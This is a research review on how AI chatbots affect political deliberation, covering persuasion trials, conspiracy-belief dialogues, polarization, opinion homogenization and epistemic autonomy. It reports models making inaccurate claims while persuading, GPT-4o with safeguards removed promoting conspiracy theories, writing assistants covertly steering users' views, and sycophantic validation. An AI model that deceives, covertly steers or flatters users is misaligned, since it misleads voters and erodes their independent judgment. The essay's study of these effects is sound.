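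None of these tests measures how well a chatbot explains a policy. Explaining a wealth tax fairly requires choosing which considerations to include, whereas a question about a registration deadline has one right answer. But the errors do show what can go wrong when nobody reviews the answers in advance. In a Deliberative Poll, an advisory board can correct a mistake in the briefing before participants read it, and an expert or another participant may catch one the board missed. A mistake in a private chat may be seen by only one person, who has little reason to doubt it.

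### How many people ask AI about politics

In a national AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 (margin of error 2.9 points), 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 12% had used or planned to use it to find out how to vote, 10% to find out how to register, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Ten percent of American adults is more than 25 million people, far more than have ever attended a Deliberative Poll, though Labow describes these shares as small.

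Estimates of how many people use AI for election information depend heavily on the question asked. Schaul and Duncan cite another recent survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. In Britain, Luettgau and colleagues estimated that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice before the 2024 general election. Of those users, 87% considered the information accurate.

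These figures do not show that millions of people are having conversations like those in DeliberationBench. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, finds that a substantial share of political use consists of working with documents and dealing with institutions. Anthropic told NPR that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. DeliberationBench participants were paid to take part and encouraged to explore their own views. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a ballot measure in two sentences may learn less than they did, and may be more influenced by which points the chatbot includes.

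## What persuasion experiments add

The chatbots in DeliberationBench had no instructions about which view to support. In a persuasion trial, researchers instead assign the AI a side and measure how far people move towards it. These trials show how much a one-sided conversation can change people's opinions, and by what means, though they don't test deliberation.

### Both sides can succeed

A Deliberative Poll could raise or lower support for a congestion charge by 6 points, and either result could reflect good deliberation. In a persuasion trial, a shift counts as a success only if it is in the direction the AI argued for. If the AI argues for the charge with a random half of the participants and against it with the other half, support may rise in the first group and fall in the second. Both shifts would count as successes, but at least one group would have moved away from what people would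 think after weighing everything.

Hause Lin and colleagues ran trials of this kind before three national elections and published them in 2025. In the American trial, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

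The American chats seldom changed how people planned to vote. The social scientist Lisa Argyle explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the chats made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

The chatbots moved voters in the same electorate toward different candidates at the same time, so opinion change alone cannot show that people have deliberated well. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle (2025) cites the ideal that people should be persuaded only by the "unforced force of the better argument", and notes that this requires reliable information about many positions. In these chats, each voter heard the case for only one candidate.

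Telling an AI to argue fairly for each side may not be enough either. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that those promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims. An AI adviser that presented both cases at equal length could still include more inaccurate claims in one of them.

### The more claims, the more persuasion

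Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, they had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. They then compared participants' agreement with those positions to that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

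Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.4 percentage points to the effect, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added 1.6. The chatbot's instructions mattered more. A chatbot told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the user's moral values worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim, true or false, was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

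A model with web access rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more true than false, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to supply facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining everything that made chatbots more persuasive would move people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Conversations with such a chatbot contained about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained between five and six, of which 16% were inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive chatbot would hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also 15 or 16 accurate ones instead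 of about five.

The falsehoods do not seem to account for the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a co-author of both the British and the election studies, told Science News that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones.

One technique in this study resembles part of the Habermas Machine. A reward model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the user's mind, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score. In open-weight models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points but unintentionally lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The Habermas Machine's reward model predicts which statement people will prefer, and it doesn't check facts either. A mediator that summarizes what people wrote has less room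 to invent things than a persuader, but this drop in accuracy is a good reason to check the mediator's statements for claims no participant made.

### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations, that compared AI models with human persuaders. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. All the human persuaders except the random online workers had good reason to try hard, because they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people towards the assigned side, compared with people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

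| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
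| AI models | Instructions to supply facts | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came largely from how much and how fast it could write. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because they limited both together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

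The limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced its effect by 4.2 points. At 0.3 points per claim, removing 25 claims should have reduced the effect by 7.5 points. The two studies counted claims with different tools, but the smaller drop suggests that each extra claim adds less when a conversation already contains many.

Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. This weakens the evidence from studies of AI mediators and advisers in which people said they had learned about the issue.

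The effect of information volume is also relevant to group discussion. On Stanford's platform, nobody can speak for more than 45 seconds at a time, so no participant can overwhelm the others with claims. The wordy AI facilitators in the charity experiment had no comparable limit. They were not trying to persuade anyone, but if the quantity of information itself persuades people, a strict word limit would be a simple safeguard.

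The AI was also better than human canvassers at getting people to donate money. In the last experiment, participants talked to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

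All these conversations were in writing, where a fast writer has the greatest advantage. The results are weak evidence of how persuasive a chatbot would be compared with a neighbor speaking in person, whom people can see and may come to trust.

### Correcting false beliefs and creating them

Persuasion can also serve a purpose most people would approve of, such as reducing belief in conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had GPT-4 argue against their reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, far more than corrections usually achieve. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy beliefs met emotional or social needs and that evidence would do little to change them.

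In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the procedure with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature at a time. The standard dialogue reduced belief by 10.9 points out of 100 in the first study and 14.6 in the second, where a conversation about an unrelated topic reduced it by 1.4. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the exchange as a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies. The effect clearly weakened only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, which reduced belief by 3.8 points.

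An AI told to inform people rather than persuade them reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. The experiment could have missed a difference of a few points, but a chatbot can evidently change minds without being told to persuade. This matters for AI advisers with no assigned side, because their influence depends on which facts they supply, whether or not they are told to persuade.

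A single tailored message retained an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect. Other evidence on the value of conversation is mixed. In the 2025 British experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly better than a generic message. If a single message can produce most of a conversation's effect, an AI-written briefing needs as much vetting as a chatbot.

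People's view of the source also has some influence. Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, though the dialogues also worked on those with little trust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested dialogues in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus among academic economists, and found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A chatbot with a partisan reputation may therefore fail to inform the people who distrust it, even when it is right.

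Two other projects tested the method on politically charged beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Dialogues that addressed each person's own claims reduced confidence in those claims more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. The strongest believers changed most, and tailoring the arguments to people's values worked about as well as tailoring the information.

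*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested dialogues about events so recent that the AI had much less evidence to draw on. The experiments began within days of the shooting of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, with 472 and 1,042 participants respectively. The dialogues reduced participants' belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts than in dialogues about older theories. It more often advised patience or asked people what evidence would change their minds. Supplying facts may therefore not be the only way to correct a belief, although the experiment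 didn't test the other methods separately.

These results resemble Fishkin and colleagues' account of Deliberative Polls, in which people change their opinions because they learn something. But the resemblance holds only if the information is true and balanced, and the same technique can spread falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the results for GPT-4o under three sets of conditions.

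| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the AI was not consistently more persuasive when it debunked conspiracy theories than when it promoted them. People also rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory, and they judged it no more biased. Adding the one-sentence instruction removed about two thirds of the false theories' advantage and hardly affected the corrections. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

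Some of the remaining 4.6-point increase may come from the few false claims that were left, but a chatbot can also make a false theory more plausible by listing true facts that seem to fit it. As Rand says in Waldron's article, arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission. Suppose there are six good arguments for a rent cap and six against. An adviser that presents only the six in favor can pass every fact-check and still be unbalanced, because it leaves out half of the arguments people need.

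A one-sided answer about a conspiracy theory is often justified because one side is wrong. Most questions in a Deliberative Poll don't have a clearly wrong side, so a chatbot's success at debunking doesn't show that it would give good advice on a rent cap. The effect of correcting the AI's false claims is more encouraging for deliberation. In the experiment with the unrestricted model, a second conversation that made these corrections lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. In a Deliberative Poll, the opposing expert on the panel can make such corrections.

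A corrected belief also doesn't mean that someone has learned to judge evidence. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake over a month and discussed their answers with an AI. Participants were 21% more accurate with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small, and everyone in it used the AI, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline. Still, there was no sign that the dialogues had taught participants to recognize fake news on their own.

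### Reducing hostility between parties

Some dialogues aim to change how people feel about their political opponents. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to chat with an AI that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. Compared with an AI presented as a member of their own party who agreed with them, an AI presented as an opponent who agreed reduced affective polarization by 5.3 points, or about 11%, and made the other party's views seem much closer to their own. Participants' own positions hardly changed.

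These conversations show that hostility can fall without persuasion, but a lower polarization score is not always an improvement. Polarization also fell when a member of the participant's own party disagreed with them, mainly because people felt colder towards their own side. In Dallas, people's warmer feelings towards the other party rested on some evidence, because they had met its actual supporters. But a designer can make a chatbot play an agreeable opponent, such as a Republican who supports gun control, whether or not many such Republicans exist. This makes people's impression of the other party more accurate only if they had been exaggerating the disagreement, as Americans often do.

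The effects of arguing depend on which side people take. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans argued for or against their own view. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, while 58 wrote an essay alone. People who defended their own view against the AI became less polarized straight afterwards, in both their feelings and their opinions, by about 0.2 standard deviations more than those who played devil's advocate. Classroom research had suggested that playing devil's advocate would open people's minds more.

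The reason may be that the chatbot takes the side opposite the one the person argues. A supporter of postal voting who argues for it gets the case against, but one who plays devil's advocate gets more reasons for what they already believed. People who argued against their own view showed a small rise in empathy over the following two weeks, but this result was exploratory and its comparison group had only ten people. Overall, the AI conditions did no better than essay writing, so the design of the exercise mattered more than whether it included a chatbot.

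### How long the effects last

Most AI-induced opinion change fades within months, though some of it outlasts the conversation. The table lists effects that researchers measured again later.

| Conversation | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o argues for a policy | Not the same for every group | 36% to 42% left after one month |
| Chatbot argues for an American presidential candidate | 2 to 3 points | About a third left after one month |
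| Leading AI models argue for a policy | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Humans argue for a policy | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, not significant |
| AI asks for a donation | 21 pence | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
| AI plays an opponent who agrees | 5.3 points less affective polarization | None detectable after at least four weeks |

Corrections of conspiracy beliefs seem to last longer, since the reductions in the original 2024 experiments lasted at least two months. It is less clear whether they make people more skeptical in general. Two months after the dialogues about the Trump shooting, participants were less inclined to see a cover-up in a second attempt on Trump's life. About a month after the Kirk dialogues, Costello and colleagues found no such effect on beliefs about a recent church shooting, although general conspiracy thinking was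 slightly lower.

An effect of 1.9 points remained at follow-up in the 2026 persuasion experiments, while the policy changes from Dallas had apparently disappeared after ten months. The persuasion effect may only look more durable because its follow-up included 2,782 people and could detect a much smaller effect than the Dallas poll of 526 could. On present evidence, neither a weekend of deliberation nor 15 minutes with a persuasive chatbot has a large lasting effect on opinion.

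Almost all these figures come from people who had only one or a few conversations with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effects. Repeated use is the more realistic case for an AI adviser, and if someone asks the same chatbot about politics every week, its selection of facts could influence them each time.

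## Whether AI narrows the range of opinions and arguments

Critics who warn that AI will homogenize public opinion may mean any of three things. The table shows what evidence would confirm each one and how deliberation without AI compares.

| Claim | What would confirm it | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions within a group become more alike | Spread falls more in groups with AI than in groups doing the same task without it, and the reasons exchanged don't explain the difference | Spread falls slightly in most Deliberative Poll groups |
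| Separate users shift in the same direction | People randomly assigned to an AI move, on average, towards the side that model favors | Everyone in a mini-public reads the same briefing |
| Fewer arguments or phrasings circulate | Texts by many AI users contain fewer distinct arguments than the same number of texts by people without AI | Human writers also repeat one another |

AI can shift the average opinion, narrow the spread of opinions, or narrow the range of arguments, and each can happen without the others. Suppose 1,000 people each discuss a sugar tax with a chatbot. If all of them become half a point more favorable, opinions are as spread out as before, but a close referendum could go the other way. If nobody's opinion moves but most people now argue from childhood obesity, the vote stays the same, but the debate suffers because people use less varied arguments.

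### Opinions within a group

Deliberation among humans narrowed opinion only slightly in the pooled Deliberative Polls, where the standard deviation within small groups fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the AI systems tested so far have not clearly narrowed opinion more than that. The one-to-one chats in DeliberationBench did not bring people's opinions closer together, and the facilitators in the charity experiment did not significantly raise agreement. In the 2022 Meta forum, people who deliberated under an automated moderator kept more of their disagreement than the control group did.

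Opinions converged in groups that used the Habermas Machine, but their task was to find a shared statement, and opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won. There is therefore little evidence that AI makes a group's opinions more alike than a human in the same role would. However, most of these studies measured only ratings, so they would not detect whether members kept their positions but began defending them in the same words.

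### Models that lean the same way

Separate users can move in the same direction only if the models they consult have something in common. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested this in *IssueBench*. They took 212 political issues and thousands of templates for writing requests from real conversations, and combined them into prompts such as a request for a blog post about AI regulation. They then classified the stance of the texts that eight models wrote in response.

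Every model had a clear default stance, which could be neutral, on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini, for example, usually took a side on 111 issues and was usually neutral on 69. The models' defaults were also nearly identical. On a measure of difference from 0 to 1, the least similar pair of models averaged 0.02. The main exceptions concerned Chinese politics, where the largest version of Qwen, a Chinese model, was often neutral about internet restrictions while the others were critical.

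For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American volunteers on a voting-advice website. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of them. On 10, the models' texts were more one-sided than the voters of either party. For example, Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, but the models wrote far more texts against it than in favor.

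*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that judging whether models agree "too much" requires a baseline for how much independent models would agree, and that the result can change with the choice of models and questions. IssueBench includes 25 topics, such as domestic violence and fascism, on which any reasonable writer would be negative, so agreement on them is not evidence of shared politics.

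The eight models also date from 2024, and most were small. Newer work supports a weaker version of the finding. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), most larger models lean slightly left on average, but models differ even within one family, and a single model can lean different ways on different issues. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares broader values and finds that models from different developers cluster more tightly than any human population.

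### Why one group cannot reveal a shared shift

A small influence that all users share is almost impossible to see in a single group, but it can matter a great deal across a country. Suppose n people change their opinions by amounts with a standard deviation of σ, and any two people's changes have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of their average change is then:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

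If people's changes in opinion have a standard deviation (σ) of 3 points and are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average change is 1.34 points for a group of five and 0.003 for a million people, because individual influences cancel out. If everyone uses the same chatbot and this creates a correlation of 0.01 between their changes, the figure for the group of five rises only to 1.37. For the million users it rises a hundredfold, to 0.3, which could be enough to tip a close vote.

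Measuring the spread of opinion within the group would not reveal the problem either, because the spread stays the same if everyone's opinion shifts equally in the same direction. Researchers need many users and a control group to detect such a shift, and they need to test several models to find out whether a different model would have moved people toward different opinions.

Forecasting is useful for studying shared errors because the right answer eventually becomes known. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. By the formula above, averaging three models with errors this similar is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent ones.

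The contrast with humans may be too strong, because forecasters' errors can correlate in this way without a shared bias. For example, two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. Individual human forecasts on the same 568 questions would be a better comparison.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch, forecasts on the website Metaculus moved in the models' direction, but no more than the eventual outcomes could explain (p = 0.36). The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, unlike a voter who knows nothing about a ballot measure.

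### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The best evidence that a model's leaning can change its users' opinions comes from experiments on writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Whenever the others paused, a version of GPT-3 suggested continuations, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad.

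*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with an opinionated assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. Their answers to a survey afterwards also moved towards the assistant's side. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion", because the assistant makes one opinion easier to express without openly arguing.

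Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others extended the work to more divisive subjects in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift.

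In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to find out what was possible. An ordinary assistant with a slight lean may have a much smaller effect, or none.

The claim that AI moves separate users in the same direction is plausible but unproven. Models have similar political leanings, and a strongly biased assistant can shift opinions, but nobody has shown that the mild leanings of ordinary chatbots shift large numbers of people. The six models in DeliberationBench had similar effects on opinion, but results from search-engine users in the British trial suggest that shared information could explain this as well as a shared slant could.

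If sycophancy pushes supporters and opponents apart, it would counteract any tendency for both groups to shift in the same direction. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which sycophantic chatbots validated users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did.

Researchers could run a sharper test on issues where models' answers differ. For example, they could randomly assign people to discuss China's internet restrictions with Qwen or with an American model, without telling either model to persuade. If the two groups ended up with different opinions, the model's own leaning would be the likely cause, whereas shared information would be a better explanation if both groups' opinions moved in the same direction.

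Human deliberation also involves shared influence, since every group in a Deliberative Poll reads the same briefing. But an advisory board can vet that briefing in advance, which nobody can do for millions of private AI chats.

### Fewer arguments in circulation

The evidence is strongest for a loss of variety in what people write. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared essays by five leading models with 1,039 short human essays from 195 New York Times debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same, but others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

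Telling the models to make their essays as different as possible helped only partly. Each model produced 50% to 55% of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made. The five models together produced 74%, and most of the arguments they missed had been made by only one person.

Kim and colleagues took one representative argument from each model, which exaggerates the difference in this comparison by removing any variety among that model's answers. The newspaper had also invited the human writers, presumably in part because they would disagree. And the models wrote alone, whereas a citizen who uses AI brings their own opinion.

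In one condition closer to that situation, the models received a particular writer's main argument, background and tone, and had to write the essay from that person's perspective. Among essays that defended the same main argument, a model writing for different people produced unique supporting points 18.4% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the human writers. Evidently, a model can give people the same supporting points as others even when it starts from their own positions.

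Common arguments also have an advantage when software chooses between texts. Two reward models trained on human preferences favored essays with a common argument over essays with a unique one in 66% to 75% of debates. An AI mediator that uses a reward model to select its drafts might also discard unusual points, although Tessler and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings by members of real discussion groups.

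Better evidence about real users comes from the petition website Change.org, which gave people in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before Australians got it. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) compared the change in similarity between petitions in those three countries with the change in Australia. Access to the tool raised average similarity by 0.056, or 23%. The effect among users was probably larger, since only a little over half of the petitions in those weeks seem to have used AI.

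Raters found the petitions written with access to AI better written and more persuasive, but the petitions were no more likely to attract comments or signatures. They were also becoming more alike, which only someone comparing thousands of them could have noticed. The similarity score combines subject, wording and structure, so it can't distinguish between people making fewer kinds of demand and people making the same demands in more uniform language. The vocabulary certainly changed, with words like "implement" and "establish" becoming much more common in titles.

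AI can make people sound alike while making their opinions look further apart. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a main experiment in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions, then edited versions that Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT had written for them. Other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. The AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike than the writers' own on 22 of 29 qualities, including confidence, but they made the writers' opinions seem more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100.

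All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same ways, so using a different one would not have restored the variety. Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred them to their own 63% of the time. The distortions were about half as large when the AI reworked a full paragraph as when it expanded a few bullet points. Organizers who want to offer AI writing help should therefore ask people to write out their opinions in full first.

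AI assistance thus appears to reduce variety in wording and tone beyond the ordinary repetition among human writers, but whether it also reduces the number of arguments people make is less certain. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) suggests a useful comparison between essays by people alone, by AI alone and by people with AI. If the assisted essays are close to the AI's own, the AI has largely replaced the writer's thinking. If they fall between the human and AI essays, the writer's ideas and the AI's have blended. The same comparison of arguments in political texts would show how much of the collapse in variety in AI-written essays also occurs when citizens write with AI.

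### AI that adds missing views

Some designers use AI to widen a discussion. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi tested a bot on groups of four or five people who talked for ten minutes about AI in health care. They first compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the chat with the list, picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it.

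In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot mentioned an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, with 2,611 people, the average was 15.4 without the bot and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it, depending on how the researchers introduced it. Labeling the bot as AI made no significant difference. The gain is real but modest, since the bot supplied three arguments and groups mentioned at most two more on average. Some participants may just have been replying to the bot.

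The bot did not make participation more equal. Groups with a moderator bot mentioned more arguments, but in the second experiment people found the discussion less representative of different views when the bot moderated. This is the reverse of the "illusion of inclusion" in the charity experiment.

*Consensus or Diversity?*, a Dutch experiment by Xia, Wang and colleagues, compared an AI that voices absent perspectives with one that seeks common ground. The researchers built profiles of typical citizens from a national climate survey of more than 12,000 people. During a discussion, the first AI identified a kind of citizen whose view was missing, described that person and raised counterarguments with evidence. The second summarized the discussion, pointed out common ground and suggested a compromise. Each group used one AI to discuss offshore wind power and the other to discuss compulsory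 home energy improvements.

With the common-ground AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The largest shift was in a group where three of the four members had initially opposed the policy. With the AI that voiced absent views, most groups became more moderate. Participants said this AI helped them understand other opinions, consider the public good and keep a few people from dominating. They noticed no difference between the two AIs in respect or equal treatment, and rated the common-ground AI better at finding common ground.

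Only 16 master's students took part, and Xia and colleagues call their results descriptive. The study also had no condition without AI, so the two groups might have moved towards the extreme anyway, as Sunstein's law of group polarization predicts. But the result suggests a risk worth testing on a larger scale. In a group that already leans one way, common ground is likely to lie on the majority's side. An AI that looks for common ground could therefore make each like-minded group more united while driving the groups further apart.

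Adding missing views could still narrow the range of arguments across groups if many of them use the same system. Each group could hear more arguments than it would have thought of, but all from the same list. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi counted only arguments on their experts' list, so they could not have seen whether the bot crowded out points that the experts had missed. To find out, researchers would have to count every distinct argument across all the groups, including those that no expert had suggested. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) presents a writing tool that shows people the typical AI answer and helps them move away from it, but only 16 people took part in the user study.

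## Arguments about epistemic autonomy

Even if people's opinions stayed varied, they would lose epistemic autonomy if they stopped working those opinions out for themselves. Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs through their own assessment of reasons. Suppose two residents turn against a congestion charge after talking to a chatbot. One learned that night-shift nurses would have to pay it and thinks that is unfair. The other only came away feeling that sensible people oppose it. A survey would record the same shift for both, but only the first knows what new fact would be a reason to change back.

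People can be autonomous in this sense without working everything out alone. Most people rely on doctors about medicine and can have good reasons for doing so. Critics worry that AI influences people without giving them good reasons, replaces their discussions with each other, weakens their skills through disuse, or gains trust it has not earned.

### Manipulation

The argument from manipulation rests on the premises that influence wrongs people if it bypasses or corrupts their assessment of reasons, and that AI influences people in this way. Hewitt and colleagues write that a model could undermine autonomy by deceiving people or bypassing their rational capacities, citing the philosophers Luc Bovens and Robert Noggle among others. Bovens wrote in 2009 about nudges, which change people's choices by changing how the options are presented. For example, putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria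 can make people eat more of it without giving them any reason to. Bovens observed that such techniques usually work best when people don't notice them.

Persuasive chatbots mostly do not bypass people's reasoning. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's dialogues lost most of their effect when the chatbot gave no evidence or reasoning, so people were apparently responding to reasons. But some of the reasons chatbots give are false, and participants in the persuasion trials hardly noticed. Deception is therefore a more serious concern for these systems than bypassing. The opinionated writing assistants were closer to a nudge, because they suggested words instead of openly arguing.

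It is also unclear whether manipulation requires intent. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on the norms behind their own conduct. They still affect their users' ability to take part in discussion. If manipulation requires intent, an ordinary chatbot with an accidental slant does not manipulate anyone. But its users still end up with poorly grounded opinions, so evaluators do better to look for steering, which requires no intent.

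*Polistemics* (2026) breaks this concern down into properties of a model's answers and proposes three standards, applied equally across parties, ideologies and languages. Answers should be faithful to the information the model received, impartial enough not to push the reader towards a judgment, and calibrated so that uncertain evidence is not presented as settled. Researchers can check all of these without recruiting participants, but checks that involve no readers cannot show whether people think about a fair answer or simply adopt it.

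Defenders of AI can reply that human deliberation also exposes participants to many influences. Briefing authors choose which arguments to include, and moderators decide when a group has heard enough. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the organizers of citizens' assemblies choose the experts, set the priorities and control the pace, and that assemblies have struggled to redefine the questions they receive. Palomo Hernández, a critic of the Habermas Machine, accepts that many of the same objections apply to other forms of organized deliberation.

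This reply defeats any argument that treats influence as wrong in itself, but it doesn't make all influence equally acceptable. In a Deliberative Poll, opposing sides can at least challenge the briefing and the experts. Revel and Pénigaud suggest that AI tools could give people more freedom to raise their own issues, since the only gatekeepers would be "seemingly subservient" language models. But a company decides how such a model behaves, and users can't observe that process.

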